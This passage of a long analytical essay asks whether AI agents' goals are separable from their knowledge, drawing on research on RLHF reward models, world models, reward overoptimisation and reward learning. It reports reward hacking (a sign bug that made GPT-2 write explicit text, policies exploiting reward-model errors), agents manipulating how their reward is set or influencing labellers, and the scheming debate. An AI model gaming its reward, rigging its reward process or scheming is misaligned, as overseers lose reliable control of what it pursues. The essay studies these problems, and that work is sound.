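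The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when a story's opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggest giving every labeller a way to stop a training run, like the cord that halts a Toyota assembly line.

GPT-2's knowledge of English worked as well for the reversed reward as for the intended one, which is free combination in its simplest form. This evidence is limited because it is an anecdote about one run, and because −r is the easiest possible replacement for r, as the case of reversed labels showed.

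A small amount of data can also reverse a reward model's preferences. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain reversed its preferences in seven other domains. The same pairs had a less complete effect on the language model it was built from. A thousand pairs from one domain can't have taught the network much about the other seven, so presumably its knowledge of them stayed the same and the way it used that knowledge to compute the score changed. The result also suggests that it is hard to replace only part of a reward, since a developer who wanted to change it in one domain would also have changed it in seven others.

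### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how an agent can switch between many rewards without learning its values afresh. They write the reward for a step as

r = φ · w,

where φ is a list of features of the step and w is a list of weights, much like the scalar head of a reward model. The successor features ψ(s, a) of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Because w is the same at every step, it factors out of the sum:

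Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w.

In the corridor, let the three features record whether the agent is in the left, middle or right cell. With a discount factor of 0.9, two simple policies have these totals:

| Starting cell | Always left | Always right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | (10, 0, 0) | (1, 0.9, 8.1) |
| Middle | (9, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 9) |
| Right | (8.1, 0.9, 1) | (0, 0, 10) |

With the reward on the left, w is (1, 0, 0), and always going left is worth 10, 9 and 8.1, as before. If the reward moves to the right, w becomes (0, 0, 1). The same table then gives 0, 0 and 1 for always going left and 8.1, 9 and 10 for always going right. An agent that has stored both policies can switch without exploring.

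Suppose the reward is in the middle cell, so that w = (0, 1, 0). Both actions take the agent out of the middle, and each stored policy is worth only 1 from there. Under Barreto and colleagues' rule, generalised policy improvement, the agent evaluates every action followed by each stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. From the middle, stepping left and then following "always right" passes through the middle again and is worth 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. From the left cell, moving right is worth 0.9 and pushing against the wall at most 0.81, so the agent goes straight back. It keeps stepping out and back in, which is the best possible policy and is worth about 5.26.

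If the stored values are accurate, the rule never does worse than the best stored policy. Barreto and colleagues also show that it falls short of the best policy for the new weights by at most 2/(1 − γ) times the greatest length of φ times the distance from the new w to the nearest w whose best policy the agent has stored. For the reward in the middle cell, this limit is 20 × 1 × 1.41 = 28, which is more than any policy could earn, so the bound guarantees nothing. For a small change of goal, from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0.05, 0), the shortfall is at most 1.

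In the formula, w represents the goal and ψ describes what happens under particular policies. The agent learned those policies for earlier rewards, so ψ isn't pure knowledge of the world.

In one experiment, an agent crossed four rooms containing three classes of object. Every 20,000 steps, the reward for each class changed to a random value between −1 and 1, creating a sequence of 250 tasks. Agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of another method that reused old policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. Agents that learned the features φ from the first 20 tasks, instead of having them supplied by hand, also did well.

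A second experiment used a simulated arm that had to reach 12 targets. The agent trained on four, and its performance improved on the other eight too. But its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already specified which goals might come up.

Later methods learn similar predictions for many weight vectors at once, from recorded experience without rewards. A user then scores a small number of states, and linear regression finds the w that best fits the scores. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the resulting policies perform about 80% as well on a standard set of simulated bodies as leading methods trained fully on the task.

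### A new reward for an existing world model

A world model can predict the effects of actions that no stored policy would take, so an agent can use its predictions to work out a new policy. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with Plan2Explore, an agent based on the first version of Dreamer. The agent controlled simulated bodies using camera images and explored without a task reward. Five small networks predicted an embedding of the next image, and the agent received an internal reward for reaching situations where their predictions disagreed. The predictions converge with more data, so this reward shrinks in situations the agent has learned to predict.

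To give the agent a task, the team then

1. applied the new reward function to the recorded experience, so that every old step had a score,
2. trained a reward predictor on these scores, and
3. trained a new actor and critic on imagined sequences, with rewards from the predictor.

The agent took no further steps in the environment. On 20 tasks it nearly matched a Dreamer agent that had received task rewards throughout, and on one hopping task it did better.

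Sekar and colleagues also trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then tested its model with new rewards for running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. Dreamer did about as badly on these tasks as an agent whose model came from random exploration, while Plan2Explore did well on all three. Dreamer and Plan2Explore both learned to reconstruct images, so the difference in their results probably comes mostly from the experience they were trained on.

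Keller and colleagues repeated this kind of test with newer agents in 2026. Agents using a single world model of a walking figure, learned through curiosity-driven exploration, matched or nearly matched a task-trained agent on several reward functions, even with camera images as input. When the team allowed some further experience of the task, they kept only the world model and the recorded data and trained the actor, critic and reward head from scratch, so any head start came from knowledge rather than a leftover policy. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses a similar division for simulated driving. After pretraining without rewards, its standard procedure freezes the dynamics and trains only the reward head, the policy and the value function.

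In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) say that neural world models are generally tied to the task they were trained on. In their model, the reward depends only on a part of the state made of explicit symbols, so the agent can adapt to any new reward over those symbols without new experience. It still cannot adapt to a reward for something that has no symbol, just as an agent cannot adapt to a reward for red walls when its hidden state omits colour.

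Free combination therefore holds in these systems, with two limits. The representation has to include whatever the new reward is about, and the agent's experience has to cover the situations in which it could earn that reward. Both are limits on knowledge, so an agent that knows more can take on more goals. The agent also has to plan or train a policy for the new reward before its behaviour changes.

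### Recovering a world model from choices

Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Researchers who study behaviour to infer an agent's goal work from its policy and a world model. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) recover the world model from a policy and its goals.

The agent receives its goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its design is otherwise unrestricted, so it may be a single model-free network with no part that anyone would call T.

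The method asks the agent to choose between two incompatible outcomes. As a simplified example, suppose a lever works 70% of the time and an experimenter wants to learn this from the agent's choices. The agent's goal is to pull the lever ten times and have it work either at most k times or more than k times, and its first action commits it to one option. With k = 6, "more than 6" has a probability of 0.65, so a perfect agent picks that. With k = 7, "at most 7" has a probability of 0.62, so the agent switches. The experimenter can infer from the switching point that the lever works about seven times in ten. Longer sequences give a finer estimate.

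Richens and colleagues prove that for small δ and large n, the error in the recovered probabilities scales as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences. In experiments, the average error fell roughly as 1/√n, even though the agents failed badly at some goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent cares only about the state immediately after its next action, its policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

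The theorem supports free combination from the other direction. An agent that can pursue many long-term goals must have knowledge that is useful for all of them, wherever the network stores it. But the proof assumes a finite, fully observed world in which every state is reachable from every other, and it allows the agent to be ignorant about rare events. We can also conclude little from the theorem about an agent trained for one reward, since an experimenter cannot vary that agent's goals.

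### The same weights on a different representation

Holding the reward fixed while the network learns is hard because the effect of the reward weights depends on the features they multiply. Suppose a reward model represents each answer by two numbers, helpfulness and length, and its head has weights w = (1, 0), so it rewards helpfulness and ignores length. If further training swaps the order of the two numbers in the representation, the same head will reward length and ignore helpfulness.

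| Answer | Before | Reward | After | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short and helpful | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.9 | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.2 |
| Long and unhelpful | (0.3, 0.8) | 0.3 | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.8 |

The network has lost no information and acquired no false belief, and w is unchanged, but the model now rewards length. If the layer that predicts words adapts to the new order, the network can write exactly the same text as before. More generally, if training turns every representation h into Mh, where M is an invertible matrix, replacing w with (Mᵀ)⁻¹w, which is (0, 1) here, restores the old rewards.

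Training is unlikely to swap two features so neatly. But in *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary changes to a representation can be just as damaging on real robots. They trained world models in simulation, then transferred them to a robot arm that inserts pegs and table legs and to a four-legged robot that walks on a slippery slope and on foam. The models had to keep learning because real physics differed from the simulator's. When the team let the encoder change but froze the reward and value heads, performance collapsed completely. They attribute the collapse to the heads receiving representations unlike those they were trained on.

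The method worked when the encoder stayed frozen too, so that only the dynamics model learned. With 15 to 30 minutes of real experience, the robots typically scored about twice as high as with any rival method. On the slope, the dynamics model's prediction error fell from 0.076 to 0.019, and it learned to predict that a foot would slip.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-TTT*, ran a more controlled version in simulation. They changed the physics of four environments in two ways each, for example by rotating the direction in which the agent's actions moved things, but kept the tasks the same. The agent had 500 episodes to adapt, without seeing any rewards. A frozen head, fitted earlier to images with known scores, scored the outcomes the agent imagined. The error in predicted representations fell by 83% on average, and the best task score rose from 0.267 to 0.678 on a scale from 0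 to 1. The encoder and the head never changed, so all the improvement came from better predictions.

Reward can remain stable while an agent learns what actions lead to, which is like learning T in the corridor. But when the agent learns to represent situations differently, the reward stays the same only if an engineer prevents the change or compensates for it. Preventing the change has drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues note that their method isn't designed for changes in how the environment looks. Levy and colleagues warn that frozen reward and value models can limit performance, especially when the value function no longer distinguishes the best real attempts from good ones.

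### Ontological crises

An agent that revises its whole model of the world needs a way to translate its goal into the new model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its utility function may not refer to anything in the new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states in an agent's model.

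He looks for two maps, one from new states to old and one from old states to new. Each may spread a state over several others with different probabilities. With a good pair of maps, either model can stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should give the same prediction as the new model. The two models should also predict the same observations. A search algorithm adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergences. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to.

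His test case is also a corridor. The agent believes there are four cells, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers there are five. The best maps from ten runs of the search match each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. The new second cell corresponds to the old second, the new fourth to the old third, and the new middle cell is split almost evenly between the old second and third. The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell has 0, as one would hope.

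With a less convenient goal, the result depends heavily on the translation. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same map would give utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent would now aim for the fourth cell and regard the third as about half as good. This treats the old goal as "next to the right end" rather than "third from the left". The old utility function does not determine which was meant, because both descriptions pick out the same cell in a four-cell corridor.

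de Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for large ontologies. In principle it could undo the swap of helpfulness and length, since one of his requirements is an exact translation whenever two models differ only in their labels. He also considers defining utility over what the agent perceives, which a new model would leave untouched. He rejects this because perceptions are only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and an agent might manipulate them.

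### Concepts that change with learning

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, distinguishes two ways that learning can change what an agent pursues. In motivation drift, the agent's preferences change, as when somebody learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, the agent starts to interpret the world differently. For example, a person who protects pets might decide that cows count as pets and start protecting them too.

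Whether the second person's goal has changed depends on how we describe it, as with the robot and its battery charger. If we describe the goal as "protect pets", it hasn't changed, even though the person now does more to protect cows.

One way to prevent motivation drift is to fix the agent's goals permanently and never let anything that merely predicts reward become rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues' three-state world shows why a designer might want this. Herd and colleagues argue that it also makes representation drift more dangerous, because if everything depends on one hard-coded concept, a change in that concept changes everything the agent does.

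People seem to have some protection because their values spread from ends to means. A Christian who loses their faith often still thinks it worthwhile to help the poor, because helping the poor had acquired a value of its own. The same effect appears in a reward head. A change in one feature can reverse the reward if w puts all its weight on that feature, but it affects only a tenth of the total if w spreads its weight equally over ten features that usually agree. Herd and colleagues offer no experiments, but the conflict they describe between the two remedies seems real, since an agent that never turns means into ends has to rely on its central concepts staying the same.

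### Optimising beyond the labelled answers

A reward model can also go wrong even if its weights and representation stay the same. As the policy learns, it writes answers that are less and less like those the labellers compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human labellers and treated its "gold" scores as the standard for a good answer. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. As they optimised answers against the smaller models, those models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

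Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed

- d(a − bd) when the team generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, and
- d(a − b log d) when they trained the policy by reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting point when d is twice as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

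Random errors in the smaller models would not explain the fall. If quality and error vary independently and by the same amount, each following a bell curve, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point above average in quality. Picking higher-scoring answers would still raise average quality, but by less than the difference in scores. A plausible cause of the decline is that the errors become larger or more systematic on unfamiliar answers.

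More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller reward models were hardly better than chance. In this set-up, a KL penalty did no more than stopping training early would, though Gao and colleagues suspect this depends on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit.

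Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the number of comparisons to the formula. If K is the KL divergence that the policy may use and M is the number of comparisons, the improvement in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Their explanation starts from the fact that the best of N independent draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average, where σ is the standard deviation. A policy with a KL budget of K can do about as well as picking the best of eᴷ answers, which gives a gain of σ√(2K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the others, so the labels can support a gain of at most about σ√(2 log 2M). The smaller limit applies.

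To test this, the team used a 70-billion-weight reward model as the gold standard. They used it to make up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on those comparisons. The formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation. This is a little surprising because the theory treats answers as unrelated, whereas training a real reward model on one comparison changes the scores of many other answers.

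Giving the policy more freedom takes many more labels, because the KL divergence they support grows only with log M, the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which supports twice the KL divergence but only about 1.4 times the improvement. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the KL budget K in proportion to log M. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

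### Fresh labels and observed rewards

In these experiments, the reward model's score for a given answer stays the same while the policy learns, but the score stops tracking what the labellers want. If all the answers they compared were about equally long, a head of (1, 0) and a head of (1, 0.5) would predict the same choices. If training happens to produce the second, which also rewards length, the policy will learn to write longer and longer answers. Studying the old labels more carefully would not reveal the mistake, but having labellers compare a padded answer with a concise one could.

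This is why Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels for the policy's newest answers. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the policy trained with fresh labels to one trained only on labels for the original model's answers. The paper reports this preference as 64% in its detailed results and 71% in its introduction. For news articles, the figure was 65%. For cheerful or descriptive stories, there was no real difference, perhaps because those tasks needed so few labels. The team found continuous labelling hard to run and recommends working in batches: labelling some answers, fitting the reward model, freezing it, training the policy against it, then labelling the new policy's answers and repeating the process.

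A change of representation also requires new labels, or at least old answers with known scores. In the example of the swapped features, the two answers and their original scores of 0.9 and 0.3 are enough to solve for the new head, (0, 1). The same principle applies to a real head, but it has thousands of weights and needs many more examples.

Planning agents that receive rewards as they act get this correction automatically. When Sekar and colleagues gave their cheetah the new task of running backward, they had to supply the rewards themselves. A program calculated the reward for each recorded step as a tenth of the cheetah's backward speed in metres per second, capped at 1. The agent's images could show which way the cheetah was moving, but not that it should run backward.

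New labels correct the reward model, but not errors in how its scores are used afterwards. In the run with the reversed sign, the labellers correctly gave explicit text low ratings, but the bug turned those ratings into high rewards. More labels of the same kind would only have made the policy's target more precise.

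## Whether shared representations refute the separate-goal picture

Heylighen's claim that language models don't separate goals from knowledge rests on an argument that also seems to apply to planning agents:

1. In the classical picture, an agent's goal is independent of its knowledge.
2. In many current systems, a neural network computes the reward from the same representations that hold its knowledge.
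3. A reward that a network computes from its knowledge is not independent of that knowledge.
4. The classical picture is therefore false of those systems.

Premise 2 is true of reward models and of the reward predictors in MuZero and Dreamer. But the argument works only if "independent" means the same thing in premises 1 and 3. The table goes through the word's four senses.

| Sense of "independent" | Is it part of the classical picture, as premise 1 requires? | Does computing reward from knowledge rule it out, as premise 3 requires? |
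| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate argument | Yes: R stands beside T, and U beside P | No: RLHF and MuZero's search both take a reward score as an input, whatever produced it |
| Free combination | Yes, in the orthogonality thesis | No, though the representation limits which rewards are available |
| Stability under learning | Only for fully described outcomes | Yes, if the representation keeps changing and nobody compensates |
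| Outside supply | By custom; Sutton and Barto require only that the agent cannot change the reward at will | In part, because the base model fills in what labellers leave open |

The classical formulas and Bostrom's thesis make premise 1 sound right. Premise 3 sounds right because a reward changes when its underlying features change, and because a base model supplies much of the reward's content. Someone who accepts both premises for these reasons has switched meanings between them.

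A shared representation is weak evidence against a separate goal. A chess program uses the same stored board to list legal moves and to check for checkmate. Changing a single sign in how it scores checkmate makes it play to get checkmated, but its list of legal moves stays the same.

The argument works if "independent" means "stable under learning" at every step. The conclusion is then that a system's goal can change when it learns new representations, as happened with the robots whose encoder kept learning while the reward head stayed frozen. This differs from the corridor agent's case, but it is a much narrower conclusion than the claim that goals and knowledge are inseparable.

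### The case against a separable goal

Another argument against the goal slot concerns the kind of network that training is likely to produce. Belrose and Pope make it in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), replying to Carlsmith's report on scheming, which means behaving well during training in order to gain power later. The report includes the argument that an AI with almost any long-term goal might scheme, whereas an AI that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to score well. Since more goals lead to scheming, training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

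Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems, and almost every function that fits the 992 gets most of the others wrong. Trained networks generalise to new problems anyway, so counting the possible outcomes is a poor way to predict which one training will find.

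Counting goals might still make sense if a network's goal came first and its behaviour followed from it, as the goal slot suggests. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism and reject it. They think that a network learns many habits, each triggered by certain contexts, and that a "goal" is an observer's summary of the resulting behaviour.

They also quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that fully separating goals from the means of achieving them is inefficient. A network that could take on any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current one, and it could not use shortcuts that work only for that goal. The two-room example supports his argument, since MuZero can drop the colour of the walls without increasing its loss. But the inefficiency matters most when a network has a single task. A chatbot has to follow many different instructions, so general knowledge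 that serves many goals is worth keeping. Dreamer 4's developers also deliberately built in a partial separation.

Even an explicit internal score may not be the system's goal. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner in which a language model writes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The planner's behavior depends on both the language model and the classifier. If the language model writes a certain kind of plan once in a million attempts, a planner that chooses among 1,000 plans will pick that kind at most once in a thousand runs, however good its score. With a very large N, Belrose and Pope expect plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect clever schemes to prevent lawsuits, such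 as blackmailing the hospital's administrator.

This is a good description of a reward model that picks the best of N answers, and it fits the fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured under heavy selection. It is less convincing for a policy trained against the classifier, because training changes which plans the system proposes.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anyone can objectively measure whether a system has a goal. Their main example is a mouse in a maze. On one published definition, the mouse is directed towards cheese to the extent that we can predict its moves by assuming it is optimising for cheese. If the maze contains no cheese, all routes are equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as searching. If there is cheese, the mouse's route may not show whether it wants this piece, any piece or just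 relief from hunger. Researchers who look inside a network for goals still have to decide how finely to distinguish one goal from another.

The same difficulty affects beliefs, because the route also doesn't show whether the mouse expects cheese or merely food. This is a reason for caution in describing both goals and beliefs, and doesn't show that goals in particular merge with knowledge. The difficulty also matters less for a reward head, which gives every answer a definite number even if nobody can say what the number measures.

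Pretraining is a better example for the critics. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, an essay mainly about planning agents, Byrnes (2025) points out that when a language model learns that the next letter in a text is "a", it becomes more likely to write "a" in that context. By contrast, someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns what happens to people in the queue, but may join it only if they want ice cream too. A base model learns what people write and becomes more likely to write it through the same change to its weights. No later step combines knowledge with a goal, so at this stage reward is not a separate input to the model in any useful sense.

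### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

None of this contradicts the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how a mind stores them. A network that represents red and blue rooms identically can't pursue a goal about colour, but an equally capable network could distinguish them and pursue that goal. A counterexample would be a level of intelligence that no agent with a certain goal could reach.

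Heylighen's point about shared training text would undermine the thesis only if acquiring human knowledge forced an agent to adopt particular values. The evidence mildly suggests that it does not. Llama and Gemma were both trained on vast amounts of human writing, yet they lean towards different values. When the bug reversed GPT-2's reward, the resulting policy wrote English just as well but pursued the opposite aim.

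This defence succeeds partly because the orthogonality thesis claims so little. The thesis could be true even if nearly every network that people train has goals closely tied to its training data. Bostrom separated what is logically possible from what is easy to build. Predicting what a particular system will pursue requires studying its training, and the thesis is almost no help with that.

### A prior over reward functions

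The classical theory can also accommodate an agent that learns its goal. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) described an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function and treats its experience as evidence about it. If h is the history of actions and observations so far, the value of action a is

Σ_H P(H | h, a) × Σ_U P(U | H) × U(H).

H ranges over the complete histories that might follow, and P(H | h, a) is the probability of each, given how the agent will act later. U ranges over the candidate utility functions, and P(U | H) is the probability that U is the right one, given everything that happens in H.

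*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone that delivers a sandwich to a customer who is either at work or at home. Suppose the drone assigns a probability of 0.7 to the customer being at work, and a delivery to the right place is worth 1. Flying straight to the office is worth 0.7. If the drone can phone the customer first, and the call reduces the value by 0.1, phoning is worth 0.9, so the drone should find out where the customer is before setting off.

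The inner sum, over U, gives one number for each complete history, so we can also describe the drone as having a single fixed utility function that rewards delivering the sandwich wherever the customer is. As with the battery charger, whether learning changes the drone's goal depends on which description we use.

The developer of such an agent chooses the candidates for U and the rule P(U | H) that connects them to evidence, rather than writing down U itself. These choices are still an input from outside the agent.

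RLHF fits this scheme fairly well. The labellers' choices are the evidence, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each choice under any candidate reward. The base model contributes to the prior, which is the probability of each candidate reward before any labels.

For a linear head on frozen features, the correspondence is exact. A quadratic penalty on large weights is equivalent to a prior in which each weight follows a bell curve around zero, and training finds the most probable head given the labels. Under this prior, the rewards of two answers A and B have a covariance proportional to h_A · h_B, so the base model's features link the rewards before anyone compares any answers. In the recipe example, the preferred recipe's features minus the other's were (1, 0), and the first base model represented "freedom" as (2, 1) and "love" as (1, 2). Their dot products with (1, 0)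 are 2 and 1, so one label about recipes raised the reward for "freedom" twice as much as the reward for "love".

Unlike Dewey's agent, ordinary RLHF keeps only one reward function, so uncertainty about what people want gives the policy no incentive to ask them.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, keep belief and utility as separate terms even when a learned reward predictor supplies the utility. *What is ambitious value learning?* allows an AI to learn its utility function from data, as long as the function is an explicit part of the AI and the AI then maximises it. Both describe idealised agents. Everitt and Hutter warn against reading too much into such results for neural networks, which only loosely resemble agents with explicit probabilities.

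### Rewards that the agent cannot influence

An agent that learns its reward from experience may be able to choose experiences that lead to an easy reward. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) notes that an agent's existing values can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the process. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) derives a condition that prevents such manipulation.

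Let μ be the environment, meaning the rule that determines what the agent will observe after each action. The agent has prior beliefs about μ, and after a complete history H its learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | H). Armstrong and colleagues call the process *uninfluenceable* if there is some fixed rule P(R | μ) such that, for every R and H,

P(R | H) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | H).

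The environment determines which reward is right, or at least the probability that each one is. The agent's history matters only as evidence about the environment, so the agent can choose how much to learn but can't change the right reward or those probabilities.

A weaker condition, *unriggability*, requires only that the expected reward function be the same whatever policy the agent follows. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

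| What the child believes about the parents | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They agree, and both answers are equally likely | none | uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | can change the answer but not the odds | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | decides the answer | riggable |

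The team then trained agents in a small grid, with the father one square to the west, the mother two squares to the east, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each step cost 0.1. An agent that already knew its mother would say "banker" still walked over to ask her, because its reward function didn't change until it heard the answer. It earned 9.5, although going straight to the money would have earned 9.9.

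When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent asked neither. Without an answer, its reward was an even mixture of the two careers, so it took the money and earned 4.9 by that mixture, but −0.1 by the standard the parents would have given.

The second result contrasts with a theorem in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025). The paper extends Jeffrey's decision theory to agents that are unsure of their own values, and proves that under broad conditions they benefit from refining those values before acting. The agent in the grid avoided learning because asking would have replaced a favorable reward with an unfavorable one.

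An unriggable learning process can still give an agent a reason to manipulate its reward. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can press a switch so that it is rewarded for losing instead. Whether or not it presses the switch, the chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent has a reason to press the switch.

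Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any process uninfluenceable. An agent that maximises whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. To prevent this, the agent can be told to maximise the reward the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still put a note in the envelope, but the note is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there. Someone still has to define what counts as writing or asking, and in a neural network those definitions would probably come from learned representations.

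The uninfluenceable case shows why premise 3 is weak. In that case, the agent's estimate of its reward depends on its beliefs about the world at every step, but the agent cannot control which reward is correct. So a reward can depend heavily on knowledge and still come from outside the agent in Sutton and Barto's sense.

A frozen reward model is also outside the policy's control. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem because the main remedy for a reward model that the policy has learned to exploit is to collect new labels. In RLHF, the danger is limited as long as each update rewards the policy only for its current answers, not for how they affect later labels. An agent that planned across several rounds of labelling would have an incentive to influence the labellers.

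### Reward as a training signal

So far, both sides have assumed that the reward is the agent's goal. Turner (2022) denies this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. He also argues that reward changes the network, making some actions more likely in some situations, and so should not be understood as a measure of how good an outcome is.

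Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network receives camera images and produces movements, while a separate training program reads the reward and adjusts the weights. Training therefore strengthens whatever computations led the robot to pick up rubbish. If the robot later works out that the button causes these adjustments, Turner sees no reason for it to want to press the button, because training has strengthened its interest in rubbish and pressing the button would only change its future behaviour.

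One might object that theorems guarantee that some algorithms find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume the agent explores far more than any real agent does. The objection's reasoning would also imply that a person would cross the world to take a drug that their brain would find extremely rewarding.

Training a Qwen model on random rewards made it write more code, which supports his second claim because nobody could have predicted that change from the reward function.

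His first claim is less secure for language models. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, and says he has not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on a lot of text about tests, graders and rewards. If it sometimes reasons about what a grader will reward and then scores well, training will strengthen that reasoning too. Turner describes this as the most direct way for an agent to become a reward seeker.

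### What remains after training

RLHF mostly fits Turner's account. Developers set the reward model aside after training, and deleting it would not change what the chatbot writes. The fact that the reward model shares representations with its base model therefore supports a conclusion about the chatbot's goals only if we also assume that the policy adopted the reward as its goal. The exception is a product that, like the hospital planner, still uses a reward model to choose among several answers.

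MuZero keeps its reward predictor and uses it before every move in Atari. Suppose it has learned the correct values, 10, 9 and 8.1, for a reward on the left of the corridor, and somebody then edits only the reward predictor to predict the reward on the right. The table shows the predicted return from the middle cell if the agent simulates moving in one direction only.

| Imagined moves | Left | Right |
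| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 × 10 = 9.00 | 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 |
| 3 | 0.729 × 10 = 7.29 | 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 × 8.1 = 7.61 |

A search one move deep still sends the agent left, because the value estimates contain the old reward. With three moves, the new reward predictions outweigh those estimates. The reward predictor therefore behaves somewhat like a separate slot for the goal, and more so the deeper the search. The value function mixes reward with knowledge of the corridor, so an engineer would have to retrain it. In Go, MuZero has no trained reward predictor, only a value function that mixes reward with knowledge of the game.

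Turner's account of the button also fails for an agent of this kind. If MuZero's model correctly predicted that pressing a button would produce a large reward, the search would favour pressing it, even if the agent had never done so before. A prediction still guides the search, and it can differ from the real reward wherever the agent lacks experience. Byrnes gives the human example of addictive drugs, which many people avoid even though their brain would reward them for taking one, because they expect they would regret it if they did. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that stops the drug from being rewarding.

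DreamerV3 is between the two, because it uses its reward predictor to train the actor but not to choose moves.

Turner's reply creates a problem for defenders of the classical picture. If reward is not the agent's goal, then showing that the reward came from outside, or was a separate input to training, does not establish what goal the agent ends up with. For a chatbot, the critics could still be right that its goals are a tangle of habits with no separable part.

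### Silver and Sutton's learned reward

Some researchers want agents that keep learning both their reward and their model of the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect future agents to learn mostly from acting in the world. They argue that human raters limit an agent's performance, because a rater judges an action before seeing its consequences and may fail to recognise a better strategy. They propose *grounded* rewards, which come from measurable effects such as exam results, a person's heart rate or the strength of a new material. A human report also counts as grounded if it describes a consequence, such as whether a cake tasted good.

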